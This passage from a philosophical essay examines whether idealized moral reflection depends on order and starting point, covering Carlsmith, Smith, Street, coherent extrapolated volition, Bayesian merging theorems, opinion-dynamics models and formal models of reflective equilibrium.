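This seems a good answer to why information matters, though Enoch disputed it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The important detail for path dependence is that the tester varies the order of the flavours. This works because the taster has stable preferences that the toothpaste temporarily hides. If every flavour permanently altered her palate, varying the order would produce several favourites, and the tester would have no grounds for calling any of them the true one. Sobel himself says that an idealization loses this rationale to the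 extent that it cannot guarantee an accurate forecast. So he can explain why Lonnie's adviser should know about dehydration, but not why she should have read Seneca before Nietzsche.

### Carlsmith's argument about fixing the procedure

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay on idealized values brings these difficulties together. His best guess had been something like idealizing subjectivism, but he came to doubt that the view could supply an authoritative standard.

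Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or direct errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you as well. If full information means reading everything, your idealized self reads it. You would then say that the novel had shown you a more compelling way to live. But before reading it you might call it brainwashing, and learning that your future self would disagree would not change your mind, since you already knew that.

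One possible test for distinguishing insight from manipulation is whether the same technique could have persuaded you of anything. Carlsmith does not think any test of this kind will separate the two unless one already has a view about which changes are improvements. The test counts against a speaker who can talk people into any opinion, who is indeed a suspicious source of values. But it also counts against people's attachment to whichever town they grew up in, which few of them consider illegitimate. The novel passes the test anyway, because it works through what it says.

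Carlsmith adds that an idealized self with truly full information would be very strange. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors performing a nonconscious computation that no present human could understand. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. But one could also turn an ant into such a being, and few people would conclude that the ant had really wanted what that being wants.

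So the idealizing subjectivist has to say which process counts, and Carlsmith argues that every way of doing this has its own fault.

If we choose the idealization procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, full information is the most promising candidate, because it leaves the person nothing more to learn about the world. But Giovanni could know all the facts and still not know which of his three views to drop. To specify the procedure further, we have to decide whether he should reflect in a calm or passionate mood, how much empathy he should have, and what counts as a bias when there is no independent truth to be biased about. These decisions depend on values, which the procedure was meant to produce.

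Using a person's current attitudes to decide how she should reflect raises three problems. First, people are often as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to do. Carlsmith suggests that someone's choice of procedure might depend on the weather, his breakfast, or the order in which he had read certain books. If you asked him which of these moods best represented him, that answer might vary too. Second, this approach gives opinions about procedure an authority that other opinions lack. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, has a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she did not have it. Most people would side with the second wish, but both are only wishes, so we need a reason why the one about her own desires should win. Third, if current attitudes fix the procedure, a person can never discover that she chose a bad one. Yet people sometimes learn that a method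 would make them lose a value they cherish, and sensibly start to doubt the method.

**Using the attitudes the person would have after idealization.** This is circular, because those attitudes depend on which idealization procedure is used. A weaker test requires only that the person who has undergone a procedure approve of it. Let E(v) be the set of procedures that someone with values v would approve of. Leaving the run r out of the earlier notation, a procedure P passes if it is in E(P(s)). Far too many procedures pass this test. The egoist novel passes, because the new egoist is glad he read it. Brainwashing that leaves someone wanting only paperclips also passes, provided that it convinces him it has shown him the truth.

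Mixing these approaches does not obviously help. Suppose that ten copies of you think for a thousand years and take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking for just as long. Carlsmith is tempted to ask why not a hundred copies and a billion years, and he finds no natural place to stop. A reader of his essay suggested improving a person in small steps, with each version endorsing the next, and Carlsmith thought this reasonable as a practical heuristic. But the same reader pointed out that an early step could change the balance between the person's conflicting desires, and the later endorsements would then carry that change forward.

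Carlsmith suggests two replies his opponents could make. The first is that the differences may disappear in the limit, so that after enough thought neither the procedure nor the order matters. The second is that people might be able to tolerate some indeterminacy, as they do with the word "bald", since Carlsmith's plausible idealized selves would still all reject options like eating bricks. The second reply seems right for many everyday decisions. The first is a hope, and when a commenter asked Carlsmith what he expected, he called it an empirical question and guessed that individuals would be fairly sensitive to where they started.

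Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose their values and cannot wait for an idealized self to report them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self. Its existence would be one more fact to respond to, even if every procedure led to Voldemort. This removes the need for a unique endpoint but leaves path dependence in place. The person who refuses does so with the values he has at that moment, and if he had read the egoist novel ten years earlier, he might have chosen the opposite just as freely.

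### Whether rational agents would agree

Carlsmith can only hope for convergence, but Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that talk about reasons presupposes it. Smith holds that you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it. That self has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith expects all such selves to want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they would not, there are no reasons of this kind. As evidence, he points out that people who argue about morality often come to agree.

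Sharon Street disagrees. In a 2009 paper defending people who do not care about pain on future Tuesdays, she argues that a perfectly coherent person could value almost anything. She calls people with coherent but strange values *ideally coherent eccentrics*, and holds that neither logic nor the facts would force them to change those values. She accepts the implication that someone who coherently valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture.

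If rationality means only coherence, a simple argument supports Street's side. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require them to be complete, transitive, continuous, and independent of irrelevant common prospects. A function *u* then represents these preferences, meaning that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected *u*. Reversing every preference produces a set that satisfies the same axioms and is represented by −*u*. Someone who wants as much suffering as possible can therefore be exactly as coherent as someone who wants as little as possible, and making their preferences more coherent will not bring them to agree.

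Smith needs a richer idea of rationality, and in later work he argued that any ideal agent must want to help other agents and avoid interfering with them. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, doubts that this kind of project can work. Immoral behaviour strikes him as mean and selfish, and he sees no reason why it must be incoherent. He compares it to making something ugly, which we would be surprised to see proved incoherent. He also insists that a subjectivist's idealization should not rule out in advance anything the agent might end up valuing. If it does, agents converge because the alternatives were excluded.

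Street's eccentrics are much weaker evidence about human beings, because they start from values that hardly anyone holds, while real people share a biology and a good deal of upbringing. The agreement among Smith's disputants is weak evidence too, since it may come from similar starting values or from meeting the same arguments in much the same order.

Smith's view also implies that the order of reflection cannot affect its endpoint, since rational agents can all share one endpoint only if each reliably reaches it. Street denies that they all share one, but this leaves open whether order matters, because a man who does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays might reach the same odd endpoint every time he reflected.

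### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future, intended to keep its programmers from imposing their own values. He begins with someone who wants a diamond but picks box A when the diamond is in box B. In one sense this person wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what someone wants in that sense their *volition*. CEV extends the idea from boxes to values. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes where they agree, and it would carry out and interpret the extrapolation as people would wish.

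Yudkowsky expected that some extrapolations would go wrong, and he named three ways of measuring how:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. You might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on chance events or on things the AI cannot compute. In the notation used earlier, P(s, r) varies with the run r.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain. Here reflection may have no stable endpoint.
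- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Carlsmith's galaxy-brained self is at a great distance from him.

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for path dependence, which shows up as spread. His main protection against it is that the AI acts only where wishes *cohere*, meaning that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might prevail over a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Preventing an outcome would take less agreement than steering the world into a narrow range of outcomes.

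An AI should apply this test to more than one simulated history. In the earlier example, Giovanni, Anna and Ben always agree on what share of income to give, but they settle on 4, 5 or 7 per cent depending on who speaks last. "Grown up further together" means that people influence one another during the extrapolation, as these three do. An AI that simulated them once would find perfect agreement on, say, 7 per cent, and might act on it. If it simulated them in every speaking order, it would find spread in the exact figure, but only between 4 and 7 per cent. It could then rule out taking nothing or taking half of their income, without choosing a figure within that range. Yudkowsky's definition requires this second test, because it counts agreement only where there is little spread.

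CEV is less fragile than theories that require a complete ranking of lives, because it needs idealized selves to agree only on some questions. A commenter on Gwern's outline noted that CEV consults these selves about which ethical theory to use, and does not need them to score how well every life goes. If the selves diverge widely, though, the AI will have little to act on, and leaving things as they are also favours some people's values over others. For example, if extrapolated humanity is divided about eating animals, an AI that acts only where people's extrapolated values agree will let the practice continue.

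The proposal also leaves open whose wishes count. Yudkowsky's default is all of humanity, which he hoped would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether embryos, people with severe brain damage, the dead, future generations, animals and digital minds should count, and whether each hemisphere of a patient with a surgically divided brain should get its own share. He mentions the option of starting with all adults alive when the AI is built and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include anyone else. But everyone outside the starting group would then depend on the sympathy of those inside it. Whether animals are included, for example, might depend on whether the group starts with people who care about them.

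How to extrapolate is equally open. Bostrom lists how much coherence the AI should require, how easily a majority can overrule a minority, and the social environment in which people's imagined selves grow up together. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss choices like these as free parameters of reflection. Yudkowsky would extrapolate as people would wish, and he meant the programmers' version to be only an *initial dynamic*, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. His proposal combines two of the options that Carlsmith criticizes, because "the people they want to be" refers to present attitudes and "as people would wish" refers to idealized ones. If the initial dynamic influences which replacement people would approve of, the programmers still have some influence over the values, although they may not know in which direction.

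Bostrom also considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, which would remove these parameters if there is a fact about what is right. If there is none, the instruction has nothing to refer to, so he suggests CEV as a fallback. Someone unsure about moral realism who follows this plan would rely on convergence in the case where no moral truth could produce it.

Developers now have to write down values for real systems. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. It asks Claude to be good in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever the correct account of that sense turns out to be. That account might involve a universal moral truth or a shared human consensus, but the constitution allows that ethics may instead depend on culture or have no determinate answers. Unlike CEV, it does not tell Claude to calculate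 what humanity would want after idealization and act on the result. It lets Claude's values develop through reflection, but only in ways that deep strands of the human ethical tradition would recognize and endorse. It also tells Claude to suspect that its reasoning has gone wrong if its conclusions seriously conflict with basic values that most people share.

Where those strands disagree, the constitution gives extra weight to the ones that emphasize cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. This favors some traditions over others, and adherents of a tradition that places no value on compromise would reject it. Anthropic does not try to settle the underlying ethical questions. It says it wants to help civilization reach a better position to think about them, and to avoid irreversible bets in the meantime.

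## Mathematical results on when order and starting point stop mattering

Probability theory provides the strongest results in favour of convergence. If people revise their degrees of belief by Bayes's rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference, and under certain conditions people who start far apart end up agreeing. These conditions are reasonable for questions such as how often a coin lands heads, but hard to meet for questions about what to value.

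### Bayesian conditioning and merging

Bayesian conditioning is a rule for someone who believes things to various degrees, which a probability function P represents. When she learns that E is true, her new probability for any claim A is her old probability for A given E:

P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E)

If someone conditions on E and then on F, her probability for A becomes P(A | E and F). If she had learned F first, it would be P(A | F and E), which is the same number. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that any finite string of evidence reduces in this way to a single claim. Reflection by conditioning is therefore not path dependent, provided that every route contains the same evidence.

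Her starting point can still matter a great deal. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts follow an election between two parties, each with two candidates. The first expert thinks candidate 1 is the weakest of the four, and the second thinks candidate 1 is the strongest. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. The first expert's probability that candidate 1's party will win falls from 5/12 to 1/3, while the second's rises from 7/12 to 2/3. The same news has moved their estimates further apart, although neither expert has made a mistake. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, shows that public information can also polarize Bayesians persistently on every issue at once.

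David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such disagreements disappear in the long run if two people share enough evidence and do not start out too differently. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities, and let the distance d(P, Q) be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one claim. Suppose that Q gives zero probability to everything that P does:

if P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0

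Both people watch the same endless stream of observations, and P_n and Q_n are their probabilities after n observations. By the theorem, Q gives probability 1 to d(P_n, Q_n) approaching 0 as n grows. If the two people agree on which claims have zero probability, each gives probability 1 to this merging of opinions. The condition is also necessary, a result that Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, credit to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

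QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* shows how slowly opinions can merge. A sceptic expects a coin to land heads about 11 per cent of the time and an optimist expects 89 per cent, but neither rules out any rate in between. The largest gap between their probabilities for the same claim about future tosses starts at 99 percentage points. In 80 simulated sequences of tosses, this gap fell on average to 49 points after 500 tosses and to 30 after 2,000. If instead one person is certain that the rate is 30 per cent and the other that it is 75 per cent, no number of tosses will change either person's mind.

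In the theorem, "with probability 1" refers to the probabilities the two people themselves assign, so their opinions may never merge if events take a course to which they gave probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart prove that if one relaxes the condition on zero probabilities slightly, a person must expect either to reach consensus or to polarize, but can no longer be sure which.

### Why merging may fail for values

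Much of moral reflection does not involve evidence in the Bayesian sense. When someone shows Giovanni that his three views about the suit and the drowning child are inconsistent, he learns nothing new about the world. Probabilities have to be consistent with logic, so an ideal Bayesian would already have noticed the inconsistency.

Conditioning also changes what people expect without changing what they fundamentally want. Of the earlier pair, one wants as much suffering as possible and the other as little as possible. They could agree completely about the consequences of every action and still always choose opposite ones. For an antirealist, ordinary moral disagreements may be like this.

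A moral realist can reply that "suffering is bad" has a probability like any other claim, and that moral intuitions are evidence about it. The experiments in *Moral Bayesianism* give this some support. They tested people's moral judgments against the rule that the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. By this measure, degrees of moral judgment behaved more like degrees of belief than like degrees of desire. This is a reason to describe moral opinions with probabilities, but it doesn't show that any evidence could settle moral questions. The merging theorem requires evidence that eventually settles every question the two people disagree about. Enough coin tosses will settle any question about the tosses, but it is hard to say what series of experiences would settle whether Giovanni must donate the price of the suit.

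Even if such experiences exist, people may disagree about what they indicate. Yeo, for example, argues that learning about the dubious origins of moral intuitions should affect only people who had given those intuitions certain evidential weights. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even slight uncertainty about what evidence indicates can prevent eventual agreement. In the paper's model, two people want to know whether the world is in state A or B, and both see the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. In the standard version, each person knows how often *a* appears in each state, so both can work out the state from the long-run frequency of *a*.

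Now suppose that each person is slightly unsure of those frequencies. Both will still learn the long-run frequency of *a*, which we can call ρ. But what each concludes from it depends on how likely they thought that frequency would be in each state:

final odds on A = initial odds on A × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

Here f_A and f_B are that person's own probability densities for the frequency in states A and B. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model there is some form of uncertainty, however small, that leaves both people almost certain that they will end up disagreeing substantially. Whether they end up agreeing depends on the shape of the uncertainty. In the main example, they do if extreme frequencies are as improbable as under a normal distribution, but not if they are somewhat more likely, as under a Pareto distribution.

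This result doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because the two people come to agree about future signals and disagree only about what the signals mean. Giovanni and his sister could learn to predict perfectly which stories make people feel guilty about distant children, but he might take the guilt as a sign of a duty while she takes it as a sign of good advertising. Since people differ far more than slightly about what intuitions are worth, this kind of disagreement seems the most serious obstacle to applying the merging theorem to values. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that two people's beliefs can stay very close for a long time and then move apart as finer details of the evidence begin to matter. A long period of growing moral agreement would therefore not guarantee lasting agreement.

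The remaining condition is agreement about what is possible. If someone gives zero probability to the claim that insects matter morally, conditioning on evidence about insects will never change her mind. Nielsen and Stewart note that when there are too many possibilities, people cannot avoid this problem by giving every one a nonzero probability. They also deny that rationality requires people to agree about which ones get zero.

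Actual moral learning does not look much like Bayesian conditioning. *Choose*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that people who learn late in life how differently other cultures think about morality rarely become very uncertain about their own views. What they learned first counts for more, whereas a Bayesian would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

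Conditioning applies only when someone becomes certain of what she has learned. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that merely make a claim more or less probable. If an experience changes someone's probability for E to *e*, and does not affect how she would judge other claims given E or given not-E, her new probability for any claim A is:

e × P(A | E) + (1 − e) × P(A | not-E)

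Under this rule, the order can matter. Suppose Giovanni is a moral realist who is unsure about two claims. E is that distance makes no moral difference, and F is that he must donate the price of the suit. He gives probability 0.4 to both being true, 0.1 to E alone, 0.1 to F alone, and 0.4 to neither. A lecture leaves him 80 per cent confident of E, and an afternoon in the shop leaves him 50 per cent confident of F.

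| Order | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture, then shop | E 0.80, F 0.68 | E 0.72, F 0.50 |
| Shop, then lecture | E 0.50, F 0.50 | E 0.80, F 0.68 |

If he hears the lecture first, it also raises his confidence in F, because he thinks the two claims tend to go together. Visiting the shop then lowers his confidence in F back to 0.50, which lowers his confidence in E too, and he ends up undecided about donating. If he visits the shop first, nothing changes, because his confidence in F is already 0.50. The lecture then raises his confidence in both claims, and he ends up 68 per cent confident that he must donate.

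Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such changes give the same result in either order only if neither alters the probabilities that the other sets. The lecture doesn't meet this condition because it changes the probability of F. When both experiences concern the same claim, the later one replaces the earlier. Someone who moves to 0.8 on E and then to 0.3 ends at 0.3, but would end at 0.8 if the order were reversed.

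Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, gives the standard reply, which goes back to Rudolf Carnap's letters to Jeffrey in the 1950s and a 1978 paper by Hartry Field. Giovanni's probability after visiting the shop reflects everything he has learned so far, including anything from the lecture. He may therefore have learned different things from two visits that both leave him at 0.50. A better measure of what he learned from the visit alone is the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of his new odds to his old ones. In the first order, his odds on F fall from 0.68 : 0.32 to even, a factor of about 0.47. In the second order, his odds don't change, so the factor is 1. Since he learned different things from the two visits, we shouldn't expect the two orders to give the same result.

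If each experience has the same Bayes factor in both orders, the difference disappears. The lecture multiplies the odds on E by 4, and the shop multiplies the odds on F by 0.47. If Giovanni visits the shop first, his probability for F falls to 0.32 and his probability for E to about 0.39. The lecture then raises E to 0.72 and F to 0.50, as in the original order.

This is a good answer to the charge that Jeffrey's rule is irrational. It is less reassuring about moral reflection, because it assumes that an argument or experience has the same force whenever someone meets it. Daniel Garber objected to Field that repeating the same experience would then drive a person towards certainty. If each hearing of the lecture multiplied Giovanni's odds by 4, he would be more than 99.9 per cent confident after five hearings, despite learning nothing new after the first. Wagner replies that Field's mathematics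 doesn't depend on treating the factor as the fixed effect of a stimulus, so a repeated lecture can have a factor of 1. But then the force of an experience depends on what came before it. A lecture on the evolutionary origins of guilt might similarly weaken the effect of a later afternoon in the shop, but might not undo that effect if Giovanni heard it afterwards. The formula takes the factors as given, so he cannot use it to work out what they should be.

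### Revising beliefs that do not come in degrees

People often accept or reject a moral view outright instead of giving it a probability. Theories of belief revision describe such people, and Daniel Bonevac used these theories in his argument against a single equilibrium. In the usual model, a person ranks the ways the world might be by how plausible she finds them, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When she learns something new, she considers only the possibilities where it is true, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of those.

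The standard postulates, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, describe a single revision. They place few constraints on a person's ranking afterwards, which determines how she will respond to the next thing she learns. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the postulates therefore allow improper responses to a series of observations, and added four more. Under one of these, someone who learns φ and then ψ, which contradicts φ, ends up believing exactly what she would have believed if she had learned only ψ.

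Suppose one adviser convinces Giovanni that distance matters morally, and another later convinces him that it doesn't. He ends up with the second adviser's view, but he would have ended up with the first's if they had spoken in the opposite order, because the theory requires people to accept whatever they learned most recently. In the earlier example, where Giovanni took up his views one at a time and kept whichever fitted, the earliest views had priority instead. Either kind of priority makes the order matter. He could avoid this by weighing the strength of each adviser's case, as in Wagner's account, but a bare ranking of possibilities does not record those strengths.

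Two people with identical beliefs may also respond differently to the same argument. According to *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011), a person's state of mind in Darwiche and Pearl's theory includes both her beliefs and her strategy for revising them. So Giovanni and his sister could agree about every moral question today and still reach different endpoints.

Philosophers have built similar models for preferences. *The kinematics of belief and desire* extends Jeffrey's approach to preference change, which it treats as making up one's mind and not as a mechanical result of desires and information. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares this model with Sven Ove Hansson's, which is based on belief revision, and notes that both describe how to keep preferences consistent when some of them change. Giovanni could use either model to work out what else to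 adjust once he has changed his mind about the suit, but he still has to decide for himself whether to change it.

### Groups that average their opinions

People who reflect together also respond to one another's opinions. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, including their own. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), he meant it as a way for experts to combine their probabilities.

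Suppose Anna and Ben discuss how much an animal's pain matters compared with the same pain in a human. Anna starts at 0 and Ben at 1. She gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and his 0.2, and he gives his own 0.6 and hers 0.4. After one round, she is at 0.2 and he is at 0.6. After two, they are at 0.28 and 0.44. The gap shrinks by 60 per cent every round, and their opinions converge on 1/3.

The agreed value is a weighted average of their starting opinions:

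agreed value = π_A × x_A + π_B × x_B

Here x_A and x_B are the starting opinions, and the influence weights π_A and π_B add up to 1. With two people, the ratio π_A / π_B equals the weight Ben gives Anna divided by the weight she gives him, which is 0.4 / 0.2, so Anna has twice as much influence as Ben. If they exchange self-weights, so that Anna gives herself 0.6 and Ben gives himself 0.8, Ben has twice as much influence as Anna and they agree on 2/3. An animal's pain then matters twice as much to both of them as in the first case, although they have heard no new fact or argument.

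*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that in larger groups, people gain influence when influential people listen to them. The influence weights depend only on who listens to whom and how much, not on anyone's opinions. An exercise in *Economic Networks* (2022) shows that a fairly small change to a network of four people can greatly reduce one person's influence. A group like this reaches the same consensus every time it starts from the same opinions and weights, so repeating the discussion would not reveal how much the consensus depends on the weights.

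Unequal weights are easy to defend when some experts have better track records than others. For values, a realist could try to give more weight to people with better moral judgment, if there were a way to identify them. An antirealist has no independent record to check, and giving more weight to people who change their minds least would reward stubbornness. The model also leaves out reasons, so Anna and Ben would move in the same way whether their arguments were good or bad. It describes one source of agreement in a discussion, and experiments on deliberating groups are needed to find out how important that source is.

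DeGroot's people keep listening however far apart they are. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause dropped this assumption in a model where people pay attention only to views close to their own. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, surveys such models. At each step, everyone moves to the average of all the opinions, including their own, that lie within a fixed distance ε:

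x_i(t + 1) = the average of x_j(t) over everyone j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

In the earlier discussion of giving, Giovanni started at 0 per cent of income, Anna at 4 and Ben at 12. If ε is 5 percentage points, Giovanni and Anna meet at 2 and Ben stays at 12. If ε is 9, Anna listens to both men, and after two rounds all three agree on about 5.1. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) states that opinions in this model always stop changing after finitely many steps, and that any two final opinions are either identical or more than ε apart. Separate camps therefore persist because nobody in one listens to anyone in another.

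People can split into separate camps even when an unbroken chain of similar views connects them at the start. Hegarty and Wedin (2014), in *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents*, studied people whose opinions are evenly spaced, each exactly ε from the next, so that everyone starts close enough to influence their neighbours. Every five steps, three people break away at each end. Sixty people would end up in twenty separate camps of three.

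More open-minded people usually form fewer camps, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2016). However, *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) reports that Hegselmann recently found a case in which slightly raising ε, people's willingness to listen, turns a consensus into five camps. A small increase can have this effect by changing who hears whom early on.

Because everyone in this model updates at once, the endpoint depends on the starting opinions and on ε, but not on the order of conversations. Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues proposed a version in which people meet in pairs, so the order can matter too. Suppose Giovanni starts at 0, Anna at 4 and Ben at 12, and any two people within 9 percentage points of each other move to their midpoint when they talk. If Giovanni and Anna talk first, they settle on 2, and Ben is then too far away to influence either of them. If Anna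 and Ben talk first, they settle on 8, which is close enough to influence Giovanni, and further conversations bring all three towards 5⅓.

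## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

In the models of opinion averaging, people's opinions move closer together without anyone giving reasons. Since 2021, philosophers have written programs in which simulated people reflect roughly as Goodman and Rawls described, by adjusting their principles and judgments to fit together. A researcher can run the same simulated person through reflection many times, or start two people with different views and see which views each ends up with.

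In one simulation design, a person considers every relevant sentence at once and looks for the best theory of them. In the other, cases arrive one at a time, and the person has to respond to each before seeing the rest. The simulated people's views tend to move somewhat closer together in the first design and further apart in the second. Much of the difference comes from assumptions the programmers had to make, which informal descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't specify.

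### Scoring a set of views

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) sets out the model that several later studies use. The model starts from a fixed list of sentences about one topic, together with their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She never accepts both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still conflict once the arguments are taken into account. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them by the listed arguments.

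Three scores, each at most 1, measure how good her views are:

- *Account* is the fit between her commitments and the content of her theory. She pays a penalty of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence that the theory implies but on which she has no view.
- *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles imply many sentences.
- *Faithfulness* is her closeness to where she began. She pays a penalty of 1 for every initial commitment she has dropped or reversed, and nothing for new ones.

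Let N be the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations. If *a* is the total penalty for account, *p* the number of principles, *m* the number of sentences in the theory's content, and *f* the number of initial commitments she has given up, the scores are:

A = 1 − (a / N)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1) / m)²

F = 1 − (f / N)²

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

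Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F

The person then keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. Next, she keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks one of them at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations to try and Z never falls. So nobody in the model can go back and forth forever, as Giovanni did about distance. But this follows from giving the simulated people a fixed score to maximize and a reason to stay put when options tie, so it is not evidence that real people would settle.

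A run can also stop at a view that is not the best available. A person is in *full equilibrium* if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and her commitments are exactly the content of her theory. In one test with 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the runs stopped at a highest-scoring combination, and three quarters of those were full equilibria.

### The trolley example in numbers

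Freivogel illustrates the model with the woman who had views about the judge, the switch and the bridge. The fourth sentence on the list, which I'll call the let-die principle, is that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. It implies her judgments about the judge and the bridge, and contradicts her judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley. She starts with the three judgments and no view about the principle. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

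She begins by choosing a theory. If she takes the let-die principle alone, the penalty is 1 for the contradiction over the switch and 0.3 for the principle itself, since she has no view on it yet. Account is then 1 − (1.3 / 4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she has not yet changed any commitments. Z is 0.942.

She could instead adopt her three judgments as separate principles. Together they imply that the let-die principle is false. The penalty for this is only 0.3, so account rises to 0.994. But systematicity falls to 0.75, and Z is 0.909. No other theory scores higher than the let-die principle, so she adopts it.

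Next she reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts the principle and still thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley, Z is 0.966. If she reverses that judgment, account rises to 1, faithfulness drops to 0.9375, and Z is 0.994, so she reverses it. Nothing changes after that, and she is in full equilibrium.

The alternative was available when she chose her theory, and with other weights she would have taken it:

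| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | May the bystander turn the trolley? | Final Z | Highest possible Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | No | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | Yes | 0.975 | 0.994 |
| 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 | Yes | 0.988 | 0.988 |

With the weights in the second row, she keeps all three judgments and rejects the let-die principle. The opposite view would score higher, but she never reaches it because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time. In the third row, faithfulness counts for so much that keeping her judgments gives the highest score, and she is again in full equilibrium. So she can start with the same judgments and the same arguments and end up in full equilibrium on either side of the question that Thomson answered both ways.

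The weights are therefore among the settings that can determine the result of a reflection procedure. Beisbart and colleagues do not say who should set them. They consider fixing the weights as part of the method, letting them vary with the topic, or leaving them to each person. They also point out that much of the dispute over whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative has been premature, because the answer depends on how much weight faithfulness gets.

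In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the original model and three variants across a broad range of weights and starting points. All four were good at removing inconsistencies, but full equilibria were fairly rare. The other results depended so heavily on the details of the setup that Freivogel and Cacean could not say which variant was better overall. In some variants, they found "tipping lines", boundaries in the space of possible weights where the model's behaviour changes fundamentally. A person near such a line could end up with very different views if she cared slightly more about simplicity.

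One could try to use probabilities instead of such weights. *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), the introduction to a collection of papers, describes a proposal by Finnur Dellsén that does this. On his account, someone is in reflective equilibrium if her degrees of belief are coherent and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that those degrees of belief confirm most. This defines the state but doesn't describe how to reach it. Two people whose degrees of belief are coherent but different could still have different best theories, so the proposal adds nothing to what the theorems about Bayesian merging show about dependence on starting points.

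### One start, two endpoints

Even with fixed weights, the model can return different endpoints for the same person. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences, two of which can serve as rival principles. The first principle implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and denies sentence 6. The second implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and denies sentence 4. Someone starts out committed to sentences 3 to 7. Each principle would account for three of her five commitments and contradict one, so the two fit her commitments equally well.

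In the run they describe, she first adopts the second principle and adds sentence 3 as a separate principle to keep it. Adopting the first principle and adding sentence 7 would have scored just as well, and the choice between them was random. She then adjusts her commitments to her theory by giving up sentence 4. After that, she drops sentence 3 from her theory because it makes the theory less systematic, and she soon stops believing it. She ends in full equilibrium with the second principle, but she would have ended in full equilibrium with the first if the random choice had gone the other way.

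The two endpoints contradict each other about both principles and about two of her five original judgments. After making the first choice, she changes her commitments to match it, so nothing in the rest of the process gives her a reason to revisit it. Critics such as McPherson predicted this when they said that several adjustments might be equally admissible at one step. Larger simulations are needed to find out how often it happens.

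### Freivogel's 26,000 starting points

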